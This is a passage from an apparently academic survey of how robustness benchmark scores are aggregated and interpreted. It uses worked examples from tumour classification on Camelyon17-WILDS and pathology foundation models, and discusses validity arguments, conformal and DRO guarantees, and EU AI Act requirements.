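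That theory also shows the limits of such rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapt the theorem to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No rule based only on rankings can do all of the following:

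- produce an overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings;
- put one model above another whenever every task does;
- prevent any single task from always deciding the result;
- make the order of two models depend only on how the tasks rank those two.

Popular benchmarks that use rankings fail the last requirement. They usually score a model by its winning rate, the share of comparisons it wins against other models across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. They then add a fourth model, N.

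| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

At first X and Y tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. Adding N gives Y 19 wins out of 27 and X 16, because Y beats N on every task and X beats it on only six. Someone choosing between X and Y would now see Y clearly ahead, even though their order on each task is unchanged and N is weaker than both.

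Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the size of the differences between scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured the stability of both kinds of benchmark. For seven benchmarks that use averages, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but preserves their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that would change the overall ranking most. For eleven benchmarks that use winning rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of that top fifth.

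They compared this sensitivity with diversity, a measure of how much the tasks disagree in ranking the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for winning rates. The search reversed 12% of pairs in SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks (diversity 0.13), and 54% in OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense (diversity 0.82).

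These figures describe a worst case that Zhang and Hardt searched for, and for averages the search could reduce a task to about 1% of its normal weight. When every task had to keep at least 10% of its normal weight, the model that moved furthest still moved between 18% and 71% of the length of the table, depending on the benchmark. The experiments cover only plain averages and winning rates. For averages, part of the trade-off follows logically, because changing the weights cannot alter a ranking on which all the tasks agree. The more the tasks disagree, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights.

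Robustness benchmarks disagree a great deal. For example, results on Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues object that researchers normally average such contradictory results without considering that the benchmarks may measure different things. By Zhang and Hardt's reasoning, the resulting ranking would also be fragile.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more optimistic, because real rankings do not come in every possible combination. They study majority rule, under which one model beats another if it does better on more of the measures. Majority rule can produce cycles. On a formal logic exam, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched through sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects.

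They prove that there are no cycles if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or 41%. A robustness benchmark could meet it if models ranged from those that do best in light fog to those that do best in heavy fog, with scores at each level of fog peaking at one point in that range.

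A consistent ranking can still be a poor one. Majority rule ranks a model above its rival if it wins by a tenth of a point at three levels of fog and loses by 30 points at two. Ignoring the size of differences does make one kind of cheating harder, though. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on benchmark data as a way of manipulating the overall ranking. If only ranks count, such training helps only when the model overtakes a rival on some dataset. Every extra point raises an average, however, so a developer could improve a model's overall position by having it memorise one dataset.

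### Whether an average represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number, HARMONY, to show whether a benchmark's average is a fair summary of a model's results on its parts. They first divide the questions into groups that the model treats similarly, judging by the probabilities it gives to possible answers. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ and its overall accuracy is μ, the group receives the weight

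pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp[−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²]

where b sets how quickly the weight falls as the group's accuracy moves away from the average, and the weights add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

HARMONY is high when many groups of similar size have accuracies near the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated it for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which makes the groups more equal. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, but it often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which contains questions about medical research. They had removed more questions from the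 low-HARMONY benchmarks, but the pattern persisted when they removed the same share from each.

They also compared subjects within one collection of exams. In college biology, where HARMONY averaged 0.85, models with higher overall scores did better in nearly every topic. In college physics, where it averaged 0.75, a model with 58.8% overall beat one with 69.6% in special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). The physics example is weaker than these gaps suggest, because each reversal may rest on a single question. The percentages match scores of 5 and 4 out of 7 in special relativity, and 5 and 4 out of 6 in electromagnetism.

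HARMONY would be a poor way to detect uneven accuracy on a robustness benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set b from the spread of the accuracies, with a minimum of 2 percentage points, so a wider spread does not always lower the score. The table applies their formula to hypothetical models tested on five equally large shifts.

| Accuracy on the five shifts | Average | Lowest | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
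| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70% | 60% | 0.87 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70% | 50% | 0.87 |
| 85, 85, 85, 85, 10 | 70% | 10% | 0.86 |

The last model fails almost completely on one shift, yet its HARMONY is nearly the same as that of a model whose accuracy never falls below 60%. HARMONY can also be low when the average describes every group exactly. If a model is right on 70% of both clear and foggy images, but 90% of the images are clear, HARMONY is only 0.47. Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed the measure to describe how performance is distributed, not how far it varies, and they recommend it as an addition to separate results for each group. The lowest accuracy in the table is far more informative about robustness.

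### Averages over severity and over measures

An average over severity levels can hide a change in which classifier is most accurate. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers in CNS-Bench at increasing levels of severity, meaning how strongly the image generator changes the style or weather. The accuracy at each level is averaged over 14 such changes.

| Severity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
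|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |

ConvNeXt-B has the better average, but CLIP leads at the two highest levels, so someone who expects heavy snow would have a reason to prefer CLIP. Part of its advantage may be artificial, because Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to help remove generated images that no longer showed the right object. This filtering was more likely to remove images that confuse CLIP.

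That filter is a less likely explanation for reversals among the other models. When images gradually turned into paintings, an ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with at low severity and more at high severity, but in the cartoon style the ranking stayed the same throughout. Dünkel and colleagues also found changes of rank when they reduced the contrast of ordinary photographs in seven steps, so the effect does not depend on generated images. They recommend reporting accuracy at several severity levels. They also record each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually in snow, whereas in the cartoon style most occurred around severity 1.5. A user could monitor for such a sudden failure if the benchmark reported the severity at which it happens.

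The two scores that Navarro and colleagues give each predictor of road users' movements both start from a ratio of errors:

ratio = reference error / model's error

The reference for "quality" is a simple predictor that uses no information about the road or other traffic. The reference for "stability" is the same model's error when training and test scenes come from a random split. They take the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, then average over five measures of error. The table averages their results over three shifts: more irrelevant road users, more dangerous scenes and different road layouts. The last column gives the collision rate in the dangerous scenes, which is how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

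| Model | Quality | Stability | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| Simple predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

The two rankings are almost opposites. The simple predictor is the most stable, but in the dangerous scenes even the best of its six guesses ended 11 metres from the true position on average, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer. A single robustness score would have had to combine the two properties, and the designers' choice of weights would have decided the winner. Each model was trained only once per shift, so small gaps, such as the difference in quality between AutoBot and MTR, may be due to chance.

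Both scores still let good results on some measures offset bad results on others. Four of the five measures assess how close predictions come to the true path and only one assesses collisions, so Wayformer leads in quality although its collision rate is twice AutoBot's and higher than the simple predictor's. A company that cares most about collisions would choose a different model. The designers use the geometric mean to penalise uneven performance, but it does this less than they intend because the ratio divides the reference error by the model's error. If the reference error is 6 metres on both kinds of scene, a model with errors of 2 and 6 metres scores √(3 × 1) = 1.73, while a model with errors of 4 and 4 metres scores only 1.5, although the average error is the same.

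### The case for a single number

An average is less noisy than the scores it combines. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of images under each of 15 shifts, and the benchmark has a separate set of 1,000 images for each shift. The standard error is 1.45 points for the accuracy on one shift and 0.37 points for the average over all 15. The noise falls less if every shift uses the same photographs, as in ImageNet-C, because an easy set of photographs raises all the scores together.

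Separate results often fail to settle a decision, such as which of two detectors a hospital should buy. If the two are equally good overall and each is equally likely to lead under any given shift, the chance that one leads under all 15 is about 1 in 16,000 (assuming the results are independent). The hospital would nearly always have to weigh some results against others. It would have to make that judgement even without calculating an average, and an explicit formula at least lets others examine it.

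A long list of results also makes selective reporting easy. A new training method with no real advantage will almost certainly come first under at least one of 15 shifts, and its inventors can put that result in their abstract. A benchmark with a fixed overall score removes this temptation if its designers chose the formula before anyone saw the results.

Averages have worked better in practice than theory would suggest. Choosing the method with the highest average did at least as well overall as Bell and colleagues' nearest-benchmark rule. An average can be a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe under all shifts.

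### Alternatives to the plain average

The main alternatives to averaging are to report the worst result, set a minimum standard for every condition, publish all the results, or weight them by the intended use. The table applies each to the imaginary models A and B. Model A had an error rate of 20% in noise and 60% in fog, while model B had 40% in noise and 42% in fog.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
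|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average error | 40% | 41% | A |
| Worst condition | 60% | 42% | B |
| No error rate above 50% | Fails | Passes | B |
| Full profile | 20%, 60% | 40%, 42% | None |
| Weighted: fog in 20% of images, noise in the rest | 28% | 40.4% | A |
| The same, but a mistake in fog costs five times as much | 76 units per 100 images | 74 units per 100 images | B |

Reporting the worst result suits cases where success elsewhere cannot make up for a failure, but it is also the noisiest choice. The classifier with a true accuracy of 70% under all 15 shifts would have a lowest measured accuracy of about 67.5% on average, because sampling error pushes some results below the true value. This effect grows as designers divide the data more finely. A developer who looks only at the minimum also has no reason to value improvements anywhere else. One compromise is to report a low percentile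 instead, as WILDS does for product reviews.

Minimum thresholds fit a claim of robustness best, since they apply to each condition separately. But someone has to justify the threshold, and a model that misses it by a tenth of a point fails just like one that misses it by 30 points. A good model is also more likely to fail by chance when there are many conditions. If it has a 97% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, it has only a 63% chance of passing them all. Designers can reduce these chance failures by using larger test sets or by failing a model only when its result is clearly below the threshold.

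A full profile of scores preserves the most information and lets users apply their own priorities, but readers must combine the scores themselves, often without knowing which differences are due to chance. Publishing the profile next to an overall score chosen in advance keeps most of the benefit and makes selective reporting easier to detect.

Weights taken from the intended use come closest to Messick's requirement, because they combine the results in the same way as the user's losses. They also make value judgements explicit. The last two rows of the table have the same errors and the same amount of fog, and the choice changes only because someone has decided how bad a mistake in fog is. However, setting the weights requires evidence about local conditions. That evidence may be scarce, or the conditions may change with the seasons. The resulting ranking also applies to only one user, so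 it cannot serve as a general leaderboard.

Users often need only a rough idea of the weights. If all mistakes are equally serious, A makes fewer than B as long as fog affects less than 53% of the images. A company that expects fog in between 10% and 30% of its images can choose A without knowing the exact figure. If the company also considers an error rate above 50% unacceptable in any weather, it should first exclude the models that exceed that limit, including A, and then use the weighted average to choose among the rest.

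## From a benchmark score to a claim that a model will generalise

A buyer who weights benchmark results by local conditions still assumes that the model will be as accurate in local fog as it was on the benchmark's fog images. The score cannot establish this, because it measures accuracy only on the test images. The buyer also needs an argument that the model will be similarly accurate on the images it processes in use.

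### The steps in the argument

Michael Kane, whose approach Shepard recommends to practitioners, asks testers to write out what they must assume to get from a score to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this method to benchmarks. Researchers define the conclusion, specify conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it. With M(F) for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the conditions and I for the conclusion, the argument has the form

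M(F) and A → I

Ambitious conclusions break down into smaller inferences. Each one in the table starts from the result of the one above it.

| Inference | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on more data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would also do so on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and the score is informative about other metrics |
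| Conceptualisation | It would do so on the task that people care about | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no worse side effects than other rules |

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 to show how a conclusion may need to be narrowed. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American 15-year-olds were doing, for instance in their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. They do not conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because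 the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features, and other studies had predicted some outcomes better.

Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail however sound the others are, so researchers should look for the weakest. *Measurement Without Validity* instead proposes multiplying the share of validity kept at each stage. An evaluation that loses 30% at one stage, 20% at the next and 25% at a third keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. The paper presents this formula as a heuristic, and it is useful for showing how modest faults compound, but nobody knows how to express the validity of most steps as a percentage. Looking for the weakest step is more practical for a buyer because it shows which evidence to ask for.

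### A hospital buys a tumour classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tumour classifier because of its score on Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour-detection task in WILDS. The hospital concludes that the classifier will find tumours in its own patients' slides.

The benchmark consists of 50 slides of lymph-node tissue with breast cancer metastases, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a model has to tell whether the middle of each patch contains any tumour. The table shows how they divided the patches and gives the average accuracy of ordinarily trained (ERM) networks over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

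| Part of the benchmark | Source | Patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 | |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| OOD test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar result from a new run of the ERM experiment. The network was right on 96.6% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, and on 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two new hospitals.

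The hospital should first check which model the score describes. Koh and colleagues ask for ten training runs with every leaderboard entry because the results vary so much, but the hospital is buying a single network. If the runs' scores are normally distributed, the best of ten should reach about 80% at the fifth hospital, although the method averages 70.3%. A seller could truthfully advertise that best score, but a network that happens to suit one hospital may not suit the next. Koh and colleagues found that some runs do well both on data like the training data and at the fifth hospital, but that data from the other four hospitals is not enough to identify those runs reliably.

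Generalisation is the inference from the test patches to more data of the same kind. The 93.2% is poor evidence even about new patients at the training hospitals, because the validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. The 70.3% comes from ten slides not used in training, so it is a good estimate for further patches from those slides and a rougher one for the fifth hospital's other patients.

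Extrapolation extends the result from the fifth hospital to hospitals that were not tested. The same networks scored 15 points higher at the fourth hospital than at the fifth, so accuracy varies between hospitals. Part of the gap arose because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which inflated the score there. They also picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. A typical new hospital might therefore be easier than the fifth, but two hospitals are too few to tell.

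When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the low score isn't simply due to the slides being hard to read. They also report that techniques designed for differences in staining can close the gap on a closely related dataset. A commercial classifier that uses such techniques might do much better than 70%, but its seller would have to show this at hospitals like the buyer's.

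Conceptualisation extends a claim about patches to a claim about patients. The original Camelyon17 challenge was to determine the stage of a patient's cancer from all of their slides. Koh and colleagues simplified the task to classifying single patches and balanced the data so that half of them contain tumour. Real slides usually contain far more normal tissue. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of both kinds of patch, which gives it 90% accuracy on the benchmark, and 1% of the patches on a hospital's slides contain tumour. Of 10,000 patches, it would correctly flag 90 with tumour and wrongly flag 990 without. Only one flagged patch in 12 would contain tumour, and a pathologist could waste time checking the other 11.

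The decision also depends on the harm a missed tumour would cause, on whether the classifier works equally well for all groups of patients, and on alternatives such as a second pathologist. The benchmark provides little of this evidence, and its designers did not claim that it would.

The weakest step is extrapolation. Accuracy on patches is far from a result for patients, but the hospital can see that gap and ask the seller for results on whole slides. It cannot tell from the benchmark whether its own laboratory resembles the fourth hospital or the fifth. Narrowing the claim to rankings, as Freiesleben and Zezulka do for ImageNet, does not help, because models with equal in-distribution accuracy performed very differently at the new hospital.

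### Newer pathology models

The networks in those experiments learned from the benchmark's patches alone. A company would now be more likely to start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images, and train a small classifier on top of it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve such models with older networks under eleven realistic disturbances and on dissimilar data. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better, and mid-sized ones matched or outperformed larger ones. The 2020 scores therefore probably understate how well a model the hospital could buy now would perform.

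However, these models also represent where a slide came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, studied ten of them on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, so one can look up which other patches it places nearby. For the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, they calculated

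robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier trained on its output identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

The medical centre also affected the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and traced each error to the neighbours that had caused it. All five centres had supplied slides for breast and colon cancer, so if the centre made no difference, one in five misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

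Later work has confirmed the problem on a larger scale. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* describes PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres.

 

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), which introduced PathoROB, found robustness deficits in all 20 models it tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the scores in this work ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that correcting for stain and centre together still left drops in performance between centres. PathoROB uses a revised index:

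revised index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same centre. A value of 0.5 means the two are equally common.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object that this index ignores many patches. On the Camelyon data, it left out between 54% and 90% of patches because their 11 nearest neighbours included neither a patch of the same tissue type from another centre nor one of the other type from the same centre. Grisi and colleagues instead measure the distance from every patch to the nearest patches of each kind and compare the two. The same-centre patches were at least as close in 9% of cases for the best of 20 models on this measure, and in 99% for the worst. An average would hide the patches for which even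 a good model is vulnerable.

Developers can reduce the influence of the centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten models, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven to give similar output for the same tissue under different stains and scanners. The revised index rose for all seven, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, so this gain is not independent evidence of improvement. Average accuracy on PathoROB's classification tasks changed by half a point at most. Better evidence comes from 38 separate classification tasks, on which the average AUC improved for all seven models.

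How much the centre matters to a buyer depends on the data used to train the final classifier. In an example from Grisi and colleagues, one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the institution. Camelyon17-WILDS doesn't test for this risk, because Koh and colleagues took equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital. A training method could therefore rank first on the benchmark and still produce an unreliable classifier when a company uses it on a less balanced archive.

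### Many images and few hospitals

A buyer may be more reassured by the size of the test set than they should be. If the 85,054 test patches were independent, the standard error of the 70.3% accuracy would be 0.16 points. But patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. We can estimate the effect with the earlier formula for families of related models. With ten slides of about 8,500 patches and a correlation of only 0.1 between patches from the same slide, the test set gives about as much information as 100 independent patches, and the standard error is 4.6 points. At that correlation, cutting more patches from the same ten slides could never make the test set equivalent to more than 100 independent patches.

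The same problem recurs at the level of hospitals. Suppose a benchmark has D domains, on which a model's accuracy has mean m and standard deviation s. If accuracies are normally distributed across domains, the 95% intervals are

for the mean of all such domains: m ± t × s × √(1/D)

for one new domain: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/D)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.78 for five domains. The extra 1 in the second formula represents the variation between domains, which remains however precisely one knows the mean. The table uses a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 6 points.

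| Domains tested | Interval for the mean | Interval for one new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73–87% | 62–98% |
| 10 | 76–84% | 66–94% |
| 20 | 77–83% | 67–93% |
| 100 | 79–81% | 68–92% |

A researcher who wants to know how well a method works on average can use the middle column. A hospital needs the last column because it is a single new domain. Testing on more images would hardly narrow the range in that column. If each of the five domains had 1,000 independent test images, sampling error would account for less than 5% of the variance between their scores, and unlimited images would reduce the standard deviation of those scores only from 6 to 5.9 points.

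For Camelyon17-WILDS, the formula gives almost no information. The recent run of the ERM experiment scored 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals, a mean of 73% with a standard deviation of about 8 points. With two domains, t is 12.7, so the interval for a third hospital is 73% plus or minus 125 points, which covers every possible accuracy. Some accuracies are still more plausible than others, but the reasons for thinking so come from knowledge of pathology, not from these two scores.

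These intervals also assume that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have been any of those already tested. Under this assumption alone, without assuming a normal distribution, a sixth domain has a one in six chance of scoring worse than all five others. A benchmark would need 19 domains for its lowest score to be a lower bound on the next domain's score with 95% confidence.

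Exchangeability holds almost by design in some parts of WILDS. Koh and colleagues randomly split camera traps and code repositories between training and test, so the test cameras are a fair sample of the cameras in the collection, though not of all cameras in the world. Hospitals enter a dataset because they scan their slides and are willing to share them, and hospitals that do neither may have older equipment or different patients. The five hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS are all Dutch, so a model's accuracy on their slides may not predict its accuracy at a clinic in Nairobi.

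Designers also choose domains to make a benchmark interesting. The fifth hospital is in the test set because its data look different, and WILDS includes only datasets on which performance fell substantially. These choices are sensible for a research challenge, but they make the scores unrepresentative of ordinary shifts, and perhaps too pessimistic.

Testing a model on data from many institutions may not show that it will generalise. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, has tissue from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each site code in the archive stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the site can infer the disease.

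### What a guarantee has to assume

A benchmark score doesn't determine accuracy on new data unless something links the new data to the benchmark data. For any classifier and any benchmark result, we can imagine two hospitals that will send the classifier the same new images, but where the correct answers differ, so that all its answers are right at one hospital and wrong at the other. The benchmark result is the same in both cases because it came from other images. A hospital that mixes the two cases could give the classifier any accuracy between 0 and 100%.

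A pathologist would object that the second hospital is absurd, since tumours look much the same everywhere. That is a good objection, but it relies on an assumption about how images relate to labels, and this assumption, rather than the score, rules out the second hospital. Benchmarks can still be useful, but a claim of generalisation is only as good as the assumption that supports it. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, similarly concludes that there will be no perfect general solution when a benchmark is not a random sample of the data a model will encounter. Groh recommends asking experts which features of the context are likely to change, testing repeatedly on fresh data, and stating a model's limits clearly.

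A simple assumption shows how a formal guarantee works. Suppose that no kind of case is more than B times as common at the new hospital as in the old data. Then

error at the new hospital ≤ B × error on the old data

The ERM networks had an average error of 6.8% on the ID data, so with B = 4 their error at any new hospital should have been at most 27.2%. At the fifth hospital it was 29.7%. The mathematics is sound, so the assumption must have been false for that hospital, which nobody could have known without data from there.

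Distributionally robust optimisation, of which group DRO is one form, generalises this idea. It looks for the model settings θ that minimise the worst average loss over a chosen set U of distributions:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here E_Q is the average over cases from distribution Q. If a developer can bound this worst case, the bound holds for every distribution in U but may not hold outside it. For group DRO, U contains the training groups and their mixtures. If a model's true error is 5%, 7% and 9% at three training hospitals, it is at most 9% for any mixture of their patients, but it could be higher at a fourth hospital. On Camelyon17-WILDS, group DRO averaged 68.4% accuracy at the held-out test hospital, slightly less than ERM.

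*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* says that domain generalisation aims for the lowest possible worst-case error across all environments, and notes that researchers normally measure the error in one unseen environment. That measurement can reveal a bad worst case but can't rule one out, because the error may be higher in an untested hospital.

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled patches that the model did not train on. It scores each patch by how poorly the true label fits the model's output, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 90th as a threshold. For a new patch, it lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new patch is exchangeable with the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any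 of the 100 places in the order, so the list includes the true label at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, tested the method on nine datasets after shifting the mix of inputs. Sets designed to contain the truth 95% of the time frequently did so less often, even after small shifts, and sometimes much less. Cauchois and colleagues then developed a version that allows for any shift up to a chosen size ρ. For one common measure of distance between distributions (half the average squared change in relative frequency), sets that cover a share β of the old cases will cover at least

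β − √[2ρ × β × (1 − β)]

of the new ones, apart from a small correction for sample size. To be sure of 90% after a shift of size 0.05, a hospital must aim for about 96% on the old data.

Choosing ρ is difficult. The fall in average accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% on Camelyon17-WILDS implies a shift of at least 0.41 by this measure, and protecting against a shift that large requires about 99% coverage on the old data. With only two labels, the method may reach that coverage by answering "tumour or normal" for many patches, which is always correct but not useful. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible ρ from variation in the existing data, but they call their approach heuristic. If the shift at the new hospital is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the average over patients, so coverage could be much lower for one group of them.

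### What the EU AI Act asks for

*Measurement Without Validity* notes that people already use benchmark scores for AI agents to justify safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance. For a tumour classifier in Europe, the most important legal test of such claims is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Software that helps diagnose cancer would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical product that an outside body must assess.

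Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its environment. It sets no minimum accuracy and names no benchmark, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires data that take account of the geographical and functional setting in which the system will be used.

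Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because drafting of the standards was delayed. For AI in medical devices, the proposal moved the start date from 2 August 2027, as set in the Act adopted in 2024, to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

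A provider could use a Camelyon17-WILDS score as part of its evidence, for example as a test of resilience to differences in staining. The score could not meet Article 15 alone, because balanced patches from one Dutch hospital do not represent the patients and laboratories for which the provider sells its product. A future standard might prescribe a particular benchmark, and passing it would then create a presumption of conformity, which affects who has to prove what but does not make accuracy at another hospital more predictable.

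### External validation

Medical researchers faced this problem with clinical prediction models, such as formulas for a patient's risk of a heart attack, long before robustness benchmarks existed. They usually address it with external validation, which means testing the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place or a later period. Koh and colleagues call testing on data from a different hospital the gold standard in medical applications, but add that researchers often skip it because such data are hard to obtain.

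External validation resembles a benchmark with held-out hospitals, but it tests a particular model for a prospective buyer instead of ranking training methods. The patients should resemble those for whom doctors will use the model. Researchers also check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of cancer for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them turn out to have it. The predicted risk is twice the actual rate, but the model may still rank patients correctly, so its AUC could be excellent. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. AUC stayed largely stable while calibration shifted with the scanner. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10% could therefore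 treat the same patient differently depending on the scanner.

One successful external validation is still a result from one domain, so the arithmetic for new domains still applies. Koh and colleagues warn that testing at a single other hospital may not be enough. The buyer can most reliably avoid extrapolating between hospitals by testing the classifier on its own slides. Suppose it runs the classifier on slides from 100 of its patients with cancer, and the classifier finds the tumour in 90. The 95% interval for the share it would find among similar patients is about 83% to 94%. For this hospital, that is more informative than an interval of 62% to 98% from five other hospitals, however many images they supply. The hospital would also need slides without tumour to measure false alarms, and would have to repeat the test after changing its scanner or stain.

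## Effects of relying on robustness benchmarks

A hospital can test a classifier on its own slides and learn that it bought a poor one, but the test cannot show whether it would have bought a better one without the benchmark. Claims about the effects of benchmarks need that comparison, which researchers have rarely made. Under the attribution condition, a harm counts against a benchmark's validity only if the harm is real, people's use of the benchmark caused it, and it resulted from a flaw in the scores. The most detailed study of a possible harm provides much stronger evidence about whether the harm exists than about what caused it.

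### Household objects in Europe and Africa

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 image classifiers, from small early networks to versions of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. It used the usual shifted versions of ImageNet and two collections of everyday photographs: DollarStreet, with 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 from six regions. In both collections, the households that took the photographs also labelled them. The table shows how accuracy improved across the 98 models.

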